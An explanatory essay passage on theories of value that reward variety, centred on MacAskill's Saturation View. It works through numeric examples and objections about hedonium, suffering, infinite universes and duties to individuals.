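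Not every theory becomes additive in a large world. One exception ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person before. Suppose each person counts 1% less than the one before, and 1,200 people already have a welfare of 100. Adding two people at 99 is then better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 is so far down the list that their extra 900 units hardly count. As the background population grows, this theory approaches a version of the rule that always puts the worst-off first, which is separable but not additive.

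Tarsney and Thomas's theorems cover only theories based on levels of welfare, so they don't apply directly to theories on which variety adds value, but a similar effect can occur there. Suppose there are two kinds of experience, and the value of the universe is the square root of the welfare of the first kind plus the square root of the welfare of the second. In an empty universe, someone with 200 units of welfare to create should divide them equally between the two kinds. Suppose instead that distant aliens have already produced 10¹² units of the first kind and 10¹⁰ of the second. Putting all 200 units into the second kind then adds 0.001, while dividing them equally adds only 0.00055. If the aliens had produced enough of every kind of experience, even someone who wanted a varied universe might fill our part of it with copies of whichever experience was rarest elsewhere.

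## Theories of value that reward variety

A critic who objects to repetition at every scale needs a theory on which differences between things can add value. Philosophers held versions of this idea long before the debate about hedonium, and many of them were trying to explain why God made so many kinds of creature.

### Plenitude and organic wholes

Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz held some form of what the historian Arthur Lovejoy called the principle of plenitude. In Forethought's draft on the Saturation View, MacAskill describes it as the view that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would want to create many forms of worthwhile life instead of only the best one.

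The principle is less of a problem for hedonium than it looks, because it assumes a God who, like the God of "Answer to Job," has unlimited resources and gives up nothing by making beetles. Someone with a fixed amount of matter would have less left for the best pattern with each beetle they made, and the principle doesn't settle whether a beetle is worth that loss.

In 1903, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore introduced an idea that does apply when resources are limited. As Carlson (2016) explains, Moore defined an organic whole as one whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. One of his examples was the appreciation of beauty. He thought a beautiful object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness by itself has little value too, but awareness of a beautiful object is very good.

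Roderick Chisholm used organic wholes to develop an idea he found in the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano, that a varied whole can be better than a monotonous one. In an example from Chisholm (1986) that Carlson retells, looking at a certain painting may be better than listening to a certain piece of music. But if you are also going to look at an identical painting, it may be better to add the music.

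Suppose looking at the painting is worth 10 on its own and hearing the music is worth 9. If a second, identical painting adds only 4, the two paintings are worth 14, while one painting and the music are worth 19. Adding a painting to both options has reversed their order, which violates separability.

The example is most naturally read as being about one person's experiences, and nearly everyone accepts that what you have already seen can affect the value of what you see next. It is a further claim that a stranger's enjoyment of a painting adds less value because you have enjoyed a similar one.

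Lemos (2010), in *Appendix A*, notes that Chisholm could define organic unities using comparisons instead of Moore's notion of a sum. For example, a whole "defeats" some of the goodness of a part if the part is better than the whole and no separate bad part explains the difference. This approach would be useful to anyone who shares Knutsson's doubt that pleasure comes in units. But two identical pleasures are presumably still better than one, so a defender of variety needs something weaker than defeat, and without numbers it is hard to say how much value is lost through repetition.

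### The copied colonies

In *Valuing Diversity* (2024), the legal scholar Michael Livermore applies the idea to whole populations. He imagines a society that sends out ships, each of which will orbit a distant star and permanently house about a million people. Under the Identical Plan, every ship carries embryos with the same million genomes. Under the Unique Plan, every ship carries a different million, but the society can build fewer ships.

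Livermore stipulates that the Identical Plan produces more total well-being, even allowing for the risk that one unforeseen problem could ruin every colony, and that the colonists don't mind having near-copies elsewhere. He still sees a reason to favor the Unique Plan. Each colony is a large community with families, friendships and free choices, so people who agree with him can't be objecting to loneliness or a narrow range of pleasures.

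Livermore calls his view heteric welfarism, from the Greek for "different." On this view, only beings with experiences matter, but a world is better, other things equal, if their experiences are more varied. He compares this with egalitarianism. Egalitarians care how well-being is distributed among people, and he also cares how it is distributed among kinds of experience. This gives him a reason to protect endangered species and languages, and also to create new kinds of artificial minds.

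He suggests measuring variety with an index devised by the economist Martin Weitzman. You start with one item, repeatedly add the remaining item closest to any already included, and sum those distances. If two ants are 1 unit apart and a monkey is 10 units from each of them, the three animals score 11. Adding a second monkey identical to the first leaves the score at 11.

A single specimen of each kind is enough for the highest score on this index. A maximizer that added the index to total well-being would therefore make one specimen of each sufficiently unusual kind of mind and use everything else for hedonium. Livermore leaves open how to weigh variety against quantity, so he isn't committed to this result. But a theory meant to rule out tiling has to take into account how many copies of each kind exist as well as how many kinds there are.

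### MacAskill's reasons for valuing variety

MacAskill asks us to imagine a moment, such as a flash of creative insight, that is far better than anything people have experienced so far. A second moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources to produce, so a civilization repeats it almost endlessly and nobody ever experiences the first. This feels to MacAskill like a tremendous loss.

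A commenter on *The saturation view some responses*, the LessWrong copy of MacAskill's replies to readers, suspects that the feeling that variety matters comes from the usefulness of new experiences. The commenter would always choose an amazing experience over a slightly less amazing one if they had no memory of having had either. But someone could make that choice for themselves and still regret that nobody had the other experience. The disagreement is over whether that regret should count.

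MacAskill also connects his comparison between a world and a single life to an older method for making ethics impartial. C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare proposed judging an outcome by imagining that you live every life in it. If you would want variety in that combined life, perhaps you should want it in the world.

Judging the world as one long life supports variety only in things that people would want to vary within a life, so it can also favor sameness. A commenter on *Population ethics and the value of variety*, an earlier LessWrong post, points out that people tend to value a second decade of marriage more if it is with the same person. People may also want to practice one religion throughout their lives, in which case this method would give us some reason to want everyone to practice the same religion.

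The post distinguishes goods that keep their value when repeated from goods that don't. Eating the same ice cream twice, with amnesia in between, seems about twice as good as eating it once. Writing a song, forgetting it and writing the same song again seems horrible. This distinction is a problem for arguments from variety against hedonium, because the simple pleasures an efficient mind might contain, such as warmth, are more like the ice cream than the song.

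MacAskill's third argument is that the first instance of an experience might be worth more than its repetitions, as may be true of many other goods. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica of it, and the first journey to the South Pole seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. He adds that people who think only welfare matters could say the *David* was special because it made a new type of experience possible.

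A commenter on Forethought's forum post isn't convinced that being first matters. The commenter doesn't care whether a polar bear in the distant Arctic walks a route no bear has walked before, if the walk affects no one's welfare. The *David* could be special because Michelangelo designed it, and the first polar explorers because they faced more uncertainty than later ones. Even if the first instance does have special value, this doesn't fit the Saturation View very well, because MacAskill wants a second copy of an experience to add almost as much value as the first, and a second *David* seems to add much less.

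It isn't clear how many people share his basic intuition. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, an essay criticizing his view, claims that most people would overwhelmingly prefer varied lives to copies of the best one, but it cites no survey, and there seems to be none that tests this directly.

The closest research is about other features of populations. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola 2022) reports nine experiments in which 5,776 participants judged populations by their size and by how happy or unhappy their members were. Participants cared about both total and average welfare. When prompted to reflect, they gave more weight to the total, so people's first reactions to a uniform world might also change with reflection. MacAskill is commissioning a survey on a different question, about lives in which great joys and great sufferings almost cancel out.

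### How the Saturation View works

Livermore's theory is fairly informal. In April 2026, MacAskill published a draft of a much more precise theory that he had developed with Tarsney.

On this view, each experience has a type, which depends on what the experience is like, including its complexity, what it represents, and whether it involves emotions such as joy or awe. The type doesn't include how good the experience is. All possible types form a landscape in which similar types are close together. MacAskill compares this landscape to a color wheel, where each type is a point with a particular hue.

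Each experience lights up its own location and others within a limited distance, called its reach. The light is proportional to the experience's welfare and may fade with distance. The intensity at a location is the total light it receives from all experiences.

A saturation function φ then converts intensity into illumination, much as an electric current produces brightness. The function always rises, but more and more slowly, and it never exceeds 1. The first experiences in a region therefore add a lot of illumination, and later ones like them add less.

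Good and bad experiences have separate intensities, I⁺ and I⁻. Each location s also has a cap, C(s), which is the most value it can contribute. If there are finitely many locations, the value of a world is

the sum over all s of C(s) × [φ(I⁺(s)) − φ(I⁻(s))].

In the full theory the landscape is continuous, so an integral replaces the sum.

MacAskill illustrates this with nine types in a three-by-three grid. The middle type, for experiences that are barely good or barely bad, lights only its own cell. Every other type spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and all adjacent cells, including diagonal ones. Each cell has a cap of 1, and φ(x) = x/(x + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives an illumination of 0.5 and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.

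A type in a corner reaches four cells, and one in the middle of an edge reaches six. Suppose the experiences of one corner type have a total welfare of 8, and those of an edge type next to it total 6. The corner type adds 2 to each of its four cells, and the edge type adds 1 to each of its six, which include those four. Four cells then have an intensity of 3 and contribute 0.75 each, and two have an intensity of 1 and contribute 0.5 each, for a value of 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. If another corner type has a total welfare of −4, it subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2, leaving a value of 2.

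Here is what some other worlds are worth:

| World | Total welfare | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Only the top edge type | 54 | 5.4 |
| The top and bottom edge types, half each | 54 | 7.6 |
| Only one edge type | As large as you like | Always below 6 |
| Every type | As large as you like | Can approach 9 |
| Only barely good experiences | As large as you like | Always below 1 |

No number of copies of the top edge type can light the bottom row, so a monoculture is always worth less than 6, or less than 4 if it consists of a corner type. The top and bottom edge types together reach every cell in this grid, so those two alone could approach 9. But MacAskill intends each type in the full theory to reach only a tiny part of the landscape, so that a world would need trillions of trillions of different types to come close to the maximum.

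The last row of the table shows how he avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. A single edge experience with a welfare of 6 is worth 3 in this grid, more than any number of barely good experiences. The same rule would limit a maximizer that could produce pleasure most efficiently by making vast numbers of mildly contented minds.

### When a maximizer stops repeating

Suppose a maximizer has 10 units of resources and can make two types of experience whose reaches don't overlap. A unit of resources buys 3 units of intensity of the first type or 2 of the second. On an additive view, it would spend everything on the first type. If each type lights a single location with a cap of 1, and φ(x) = x/(1 + x), the results are different:

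| Spent on first type | Spent on second type | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.847 |
| 4.54 | 5.46 | 1.848 |

To find the best split, let r be the amount spent on the first type and s the amount spent on the second. The maximizer should keep moving resources until another unit would add the same value to either type:

3/(1 + 3r)² = 2/(1 + 2s)², with r + s = 10.

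The solution is about r = 4.54 and s = 5.46. The less efficient type gets more than half the budget because it takes more resources to brighten. If the budget were below about 0.075 units, the maximizer would make only the first type.

If the two types were similar enough to light exactly the same location, their intensities would add up before saturation, and the maximizer would again make only the first. The maximizer therefore gains almost nothing by changing the shade of one dot in a blissful mind's visual field, unlike under unification.

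The maximizer would divide its resources even if value had no ceiling. If we replace x/(1 + x) with the logarithm of 1 + x, which rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit, the best split is about 5.1 to 4.9. A reader of Forethought's summary asks why MacAskill chose a ceiling over a logarithm. He needs the ceiling because, with a logarithm, enough barely good lives could again outweigh any utopia.

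The faster a type saturates, the sooner the maximizer switches. MacAskill prefers what he calls soft saturation, in which additional copies keep almost their full value until there are a great many of them. He suggests that a type might need trillions of trillions of trillions of copies, or about 10³⁶, to get halfway to its ceiling. If we stretch the curve in the example to match, the maximizer would make over 2 × 10³⁵ copies of the first experience before making any of the second.

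He also suggests using a curve that stays straight for longer, such as

φ(x) = x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10).

The maximizer would then start on the second type only when the first had reached 89% of its ceiling, compared with 18% on the simpler curve.

Even the most varied future would contain a lot of repetition. Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could hold 10⁵² human-like lives. If a maximizer divided them equally among a trillion trillion types, there would still be 10²⁸ near-copies of each. But in Variety, hardly anyone has a near-duplicate. Someone who prefers Variety because its people are distinctive might be disappointed by the best universe on the Saturation View.

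That universe might also consist of many kinds of hedonium. MacAskill leans toward assigning types to experiences, not to whole lives. A maximizer could then find the smallest mind that can feel awe and the smallest that can feel affection, and make enormous numbers of both. No mind would need to feel more than one thing. A critic who objects to hedonium because its minds are so simple would object to these minds for the same reason.

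MacAskill prefers to classify experiences rather than whole lives by type. If whole lives had types, we would have a reason to help people with unusual lives before people with ordinary lives, even if the ordinary people were worse off and we could help them more. Livermore discusses a similar problem, in which a doctor can save either a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform one. He thinks equal respect may outweigh variety in this case, but he still prefers to compare whole lives, partly because it is hard to say where one experience ends and the next begins.

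In the first world of his example, Abe, Betty and Caleb each have experiences X, Y and Z. In the second, Abe has X, Y and Z, Betty has X, Y and Y, and Caleb has X, Z and Z. Each experience occurs three times in both worlds, so the worlds are equally varied if we compare experiences. If we compare lives, the second world is more varied, because everyone in the first has the same life.

### Suffering that hardly counts

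By default, MacAskill treats suffering like happiness, so each addition of the same kind of suffering worsens the world by less than the one before. He considers the difficulty of handling very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view.

Suppose a certain kind of torture has an intensity of 999 at one location. With φ(x) = x/(1 + x), it subtracts 0.999. Adding another 1,000 units of the same torture more than doubles the suffering but subtracts only 0.0005 more. A trivial pleasure of a new type, with an intensity of 0.001, adds almost 0.001. Adding both the torture and the pleasure would therefore be better than adding neither.

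Dolorium makes the problem worse. Suppose a galaxy full of one experience brings its type very close to the ceiling. A civilization could then fill two galaxies with two different joys and 20 billion with one kind of torture, and the total value would be about 2 − 1 = 1, making that future better than an empty universe.

Tobias Häberli, a commenter on Forethought's post, objects that torture is no less bad for its victim because others have already suffered something similar. Another reader worries that the view would make factory farming seem less bad, since so many of the animals have similar experiences. Soft saturation would largely resolve the second worry, because even trillions of animals are few compared with 10³⁶. But it wouldn't help with 20 billion galaxies of dolorium if they held enough minds to saturate the type.

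One change MacAskill considers, in Forethought's replies to readers, is to treat all suffering as a single type that affects the whole landscape. A universe of dolorium would then be terrible, because it would make every location worse. But all suffering would also share one limit on how much it could count, so once there was enough suffering of any kind, more of any kind would hardly matter.

Another option is to let suffering add up without limit while keeping the ceiling on good experiences. Livermore prefers something like this. He thinks suffering should count equally whether it is common or rare, and sees no reason why happiness and suffering must work the same way.

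MacAskill rejects this option because it would let tiny risks of suffering outweigh everything else. Under it, a billion galaxies of certain suffering could be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss with a minuscule chance of enough barely bad lives. Setting a lower limit much further from zero than the upper one would reduce both problems. Enough varied suffering would then outweigh any amount of happiness, and MacAskill isn't sure whether that is a flaw.

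He points out that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get has trouble with suffering if we also maximize expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. An act would add one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If there is already enough suffering, the trillion lives make almost no difference to the total, so the theory favors taking the risk. The Saturation View is therefore not the only theory with this problem, but total utilitarians can avoid it if they are willing to accept extreme gambles.

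### An infinite universe

If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every experience people could create may already exist infinitely many times. Under a theory that rewards variety, creating any of them again would add no value. Readers of Forethought's summary and replies object that nothing we did, including murder, would then make the world better or worse.

MacAskill acknowledges in the draft that we may live in such a universe. His preferred solution is to measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes and infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive number). A fully lit region would still be an infinitesimal distance below its ceiling, so one more happy person would bring it slightly closer.

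This lets us say that saving a life is better than not saving it. But all our options would have the same ordinary value, and we would have to choose among them using only infinitesimal differences. MacAskill replies that total utilitarianism does no better when it gives both options an infinite total. His view at least implies that adding a few very different happy lives would improve an infinite universe with one kind of experience.

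A supporter could also argue that we should act as though the universe were finite. If nothing we do affects the ordinary value of an infinite universe, then the possibility that the universe is infinite gives us no reason to prefer one choice to another. So even a 1% chance that it is finite and far from saturated would settle what we should do. This helps with practical decisions, but someone who became certain that the universe was infinite would still have only infinitesimal differences in value to guide their choices.

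### Who draws the landscape

The results all depend on how different two experiences must be to count as different types. If a change in one dot were enough, the maximizer could fill the universe with almost identical minds. If all pleasures belonged to a single type, it would make ordinary hedonium.

MacAskill suggests treating types and distances as mathematical structures that "generate the axiology we want," where an axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. He doesn't claim to have discovered the right landscape. Cosmos Institute objects that a theorist who adjusts the landscape to match his intuitions will get the answers he wants.

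The problem is clearest with barely good experiences. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, MacAskill assumes that they can cover only a small part of the landscape. Paolo Lammens, another commenter on Forethought's post, calls this "philosophical wishful thinking." There may be more ways for a life to be barely good than to be wonderful.

MacAskill has an independent argument for the assumption. A bike ride can be barely pleasant, but he thinks a creative insight or an experience of the sublime can't be, and he doesn't see many kinds of experience that exist only in barely good forms. This argument is plausible for single experiences, although many people have had creative insights that were barely worth having. It is weaker for whole lives, since a life full of extraordinary joys and miseries could be barely good overall. If we assign types to experiences, MacAskill's view therefore allows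 a world of such lives to be better than a smaller utopia, which he doesn't find repugnant.

He also defends using intuitions to choose the landscape. If we judge, after careful thought, that a world of barely good lives lacks the kind of variety worth having, he thinks a theory should reflect that. Philosophers often adjust theories in this way, and total utilitarians also appeal to intuitions, such as the intuition that how well the ancient Egyptians lived is irrelevant to what we should do now. The drawback is that the Saturation View can't give someone who likes Homogeneity an independent reason to dislike it.

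Cosmos Institute's account of variety goes back to Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill. Mill thought that people have to discover which lives are worth living through "experiments in living," because nobody can work it out in advance. This is a good reason not to let one planner choose a pattern for the universe today. But it doesn't explain why repetition would be bad once people had finished experimenting and knew which life was best.

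### Variety that benefits nobody

Thornley objected that the landscape may be brighter in Variety than in Homogeneity, but nobody is better off for that. A reader of Forethought's summary gives a more extreme example, in which bliss of a certain kind has saturated and nobody has ever tasted anything like an M&M. Giving one person an M&M could then be better than giving vast numbers of people that kind of bliss.

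This follows if the bliss is close enough to its ceiling and the taste of an M&M is far enough from every other experience. With soft saturation, it could happen only after an astronomical number of people had enjoyed almost the same bliss. MacAskill might add that the M&M would have to bring more than trivial new value, since barely good experiences have a short reach. But neither reply addresses the loss to the people who would miss out on the bliss, which would be just as good for them as for those who came earlier.

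Another reader asks whether it would be better to give extra resources to a few wealthy tycoons than to share them among a billion people with similar, moderately good lives. MacAskill says it can be, but only if the money changes what the tycoons' experiences are like, because welfare isn't part of an experience's type. If the types of experience stay the same, he still accepts the Pareto principle.

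A commenter on *Population ethics and the value of variety* imagines a choice between rescuing eleven identical people and rescuing ten who are all different. The eleven could reasonably argue that they should be saved because there are more of them. With soft saturation, MacAskill could agree, since an eleventh copy adds almost as much value as the first. But he would then have to say that ten different people are hardly more valuable than ten identical ones, although the post relies on the intuition that the different people are more valuable. Slower saturation therefore reduces the view's conflict with our duties to individuals, but it also makes the view worse at explaining why small-scale variety seems valuable.

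MacAskill offers one speculative way to make variety matter to someone. Derek Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, such as the link between your memories now and your experiences years ago. If such links didn't have to be causal, someone in a distant galaxy with a mind almost exactly like yours might in a sense be part of your life. Repeating your experiences there would then be like repeating them here. A reader of the LessWrong copy finds the comparison weak, because people judge their lives as wholes with a shape and a direction, not just as collections of different kinds of good experience.

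### How far separability fails

Anyone who thinks variety adds value has to give up some separability, but MacAskill argues that his view gives up less than others do. On his view, if two populations cover completely different parts of the landscape, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. But on an average or variable-value view, almost any group of strangers can affect the value of a new life.

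In the example with a budget of 10, suppose aliens have already made 30 units of intensity of a third type that doesn't overlap with either of ours. This doesn't change the best split. If they have made 30 units of our first type instead, we should put the whole budget into the second. Even after we had put 10 units into the second type, another unit there would add about 0.0041, compared with 0.0028 for the first unit we put into the first type.

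The ancient Egyptians and distant aliens therefore matter only if they have had experiences very similar to those we might create. Under soft saturation, they would also have to be extraordinarily numerous. MacAskill compares total utilitarianism to Newtonian mechanics, which is accurate enough for ordinary purposes and fails only in extreme conditions.

Häberli replies that population ethics is largely about extreme conditions. The Repugnant Conclusion depends on enormous populations, so if MacAskill can use it against total utilitarianism, others can use enormous populations against him. Any plan to fill billions of galaxies, whether with hedonium or with a great variety of minds, also involves enormous populations. At that scale, the experiences of distant aliens could determine which types we should make, and we would probably have no way to find out what those experiences were.
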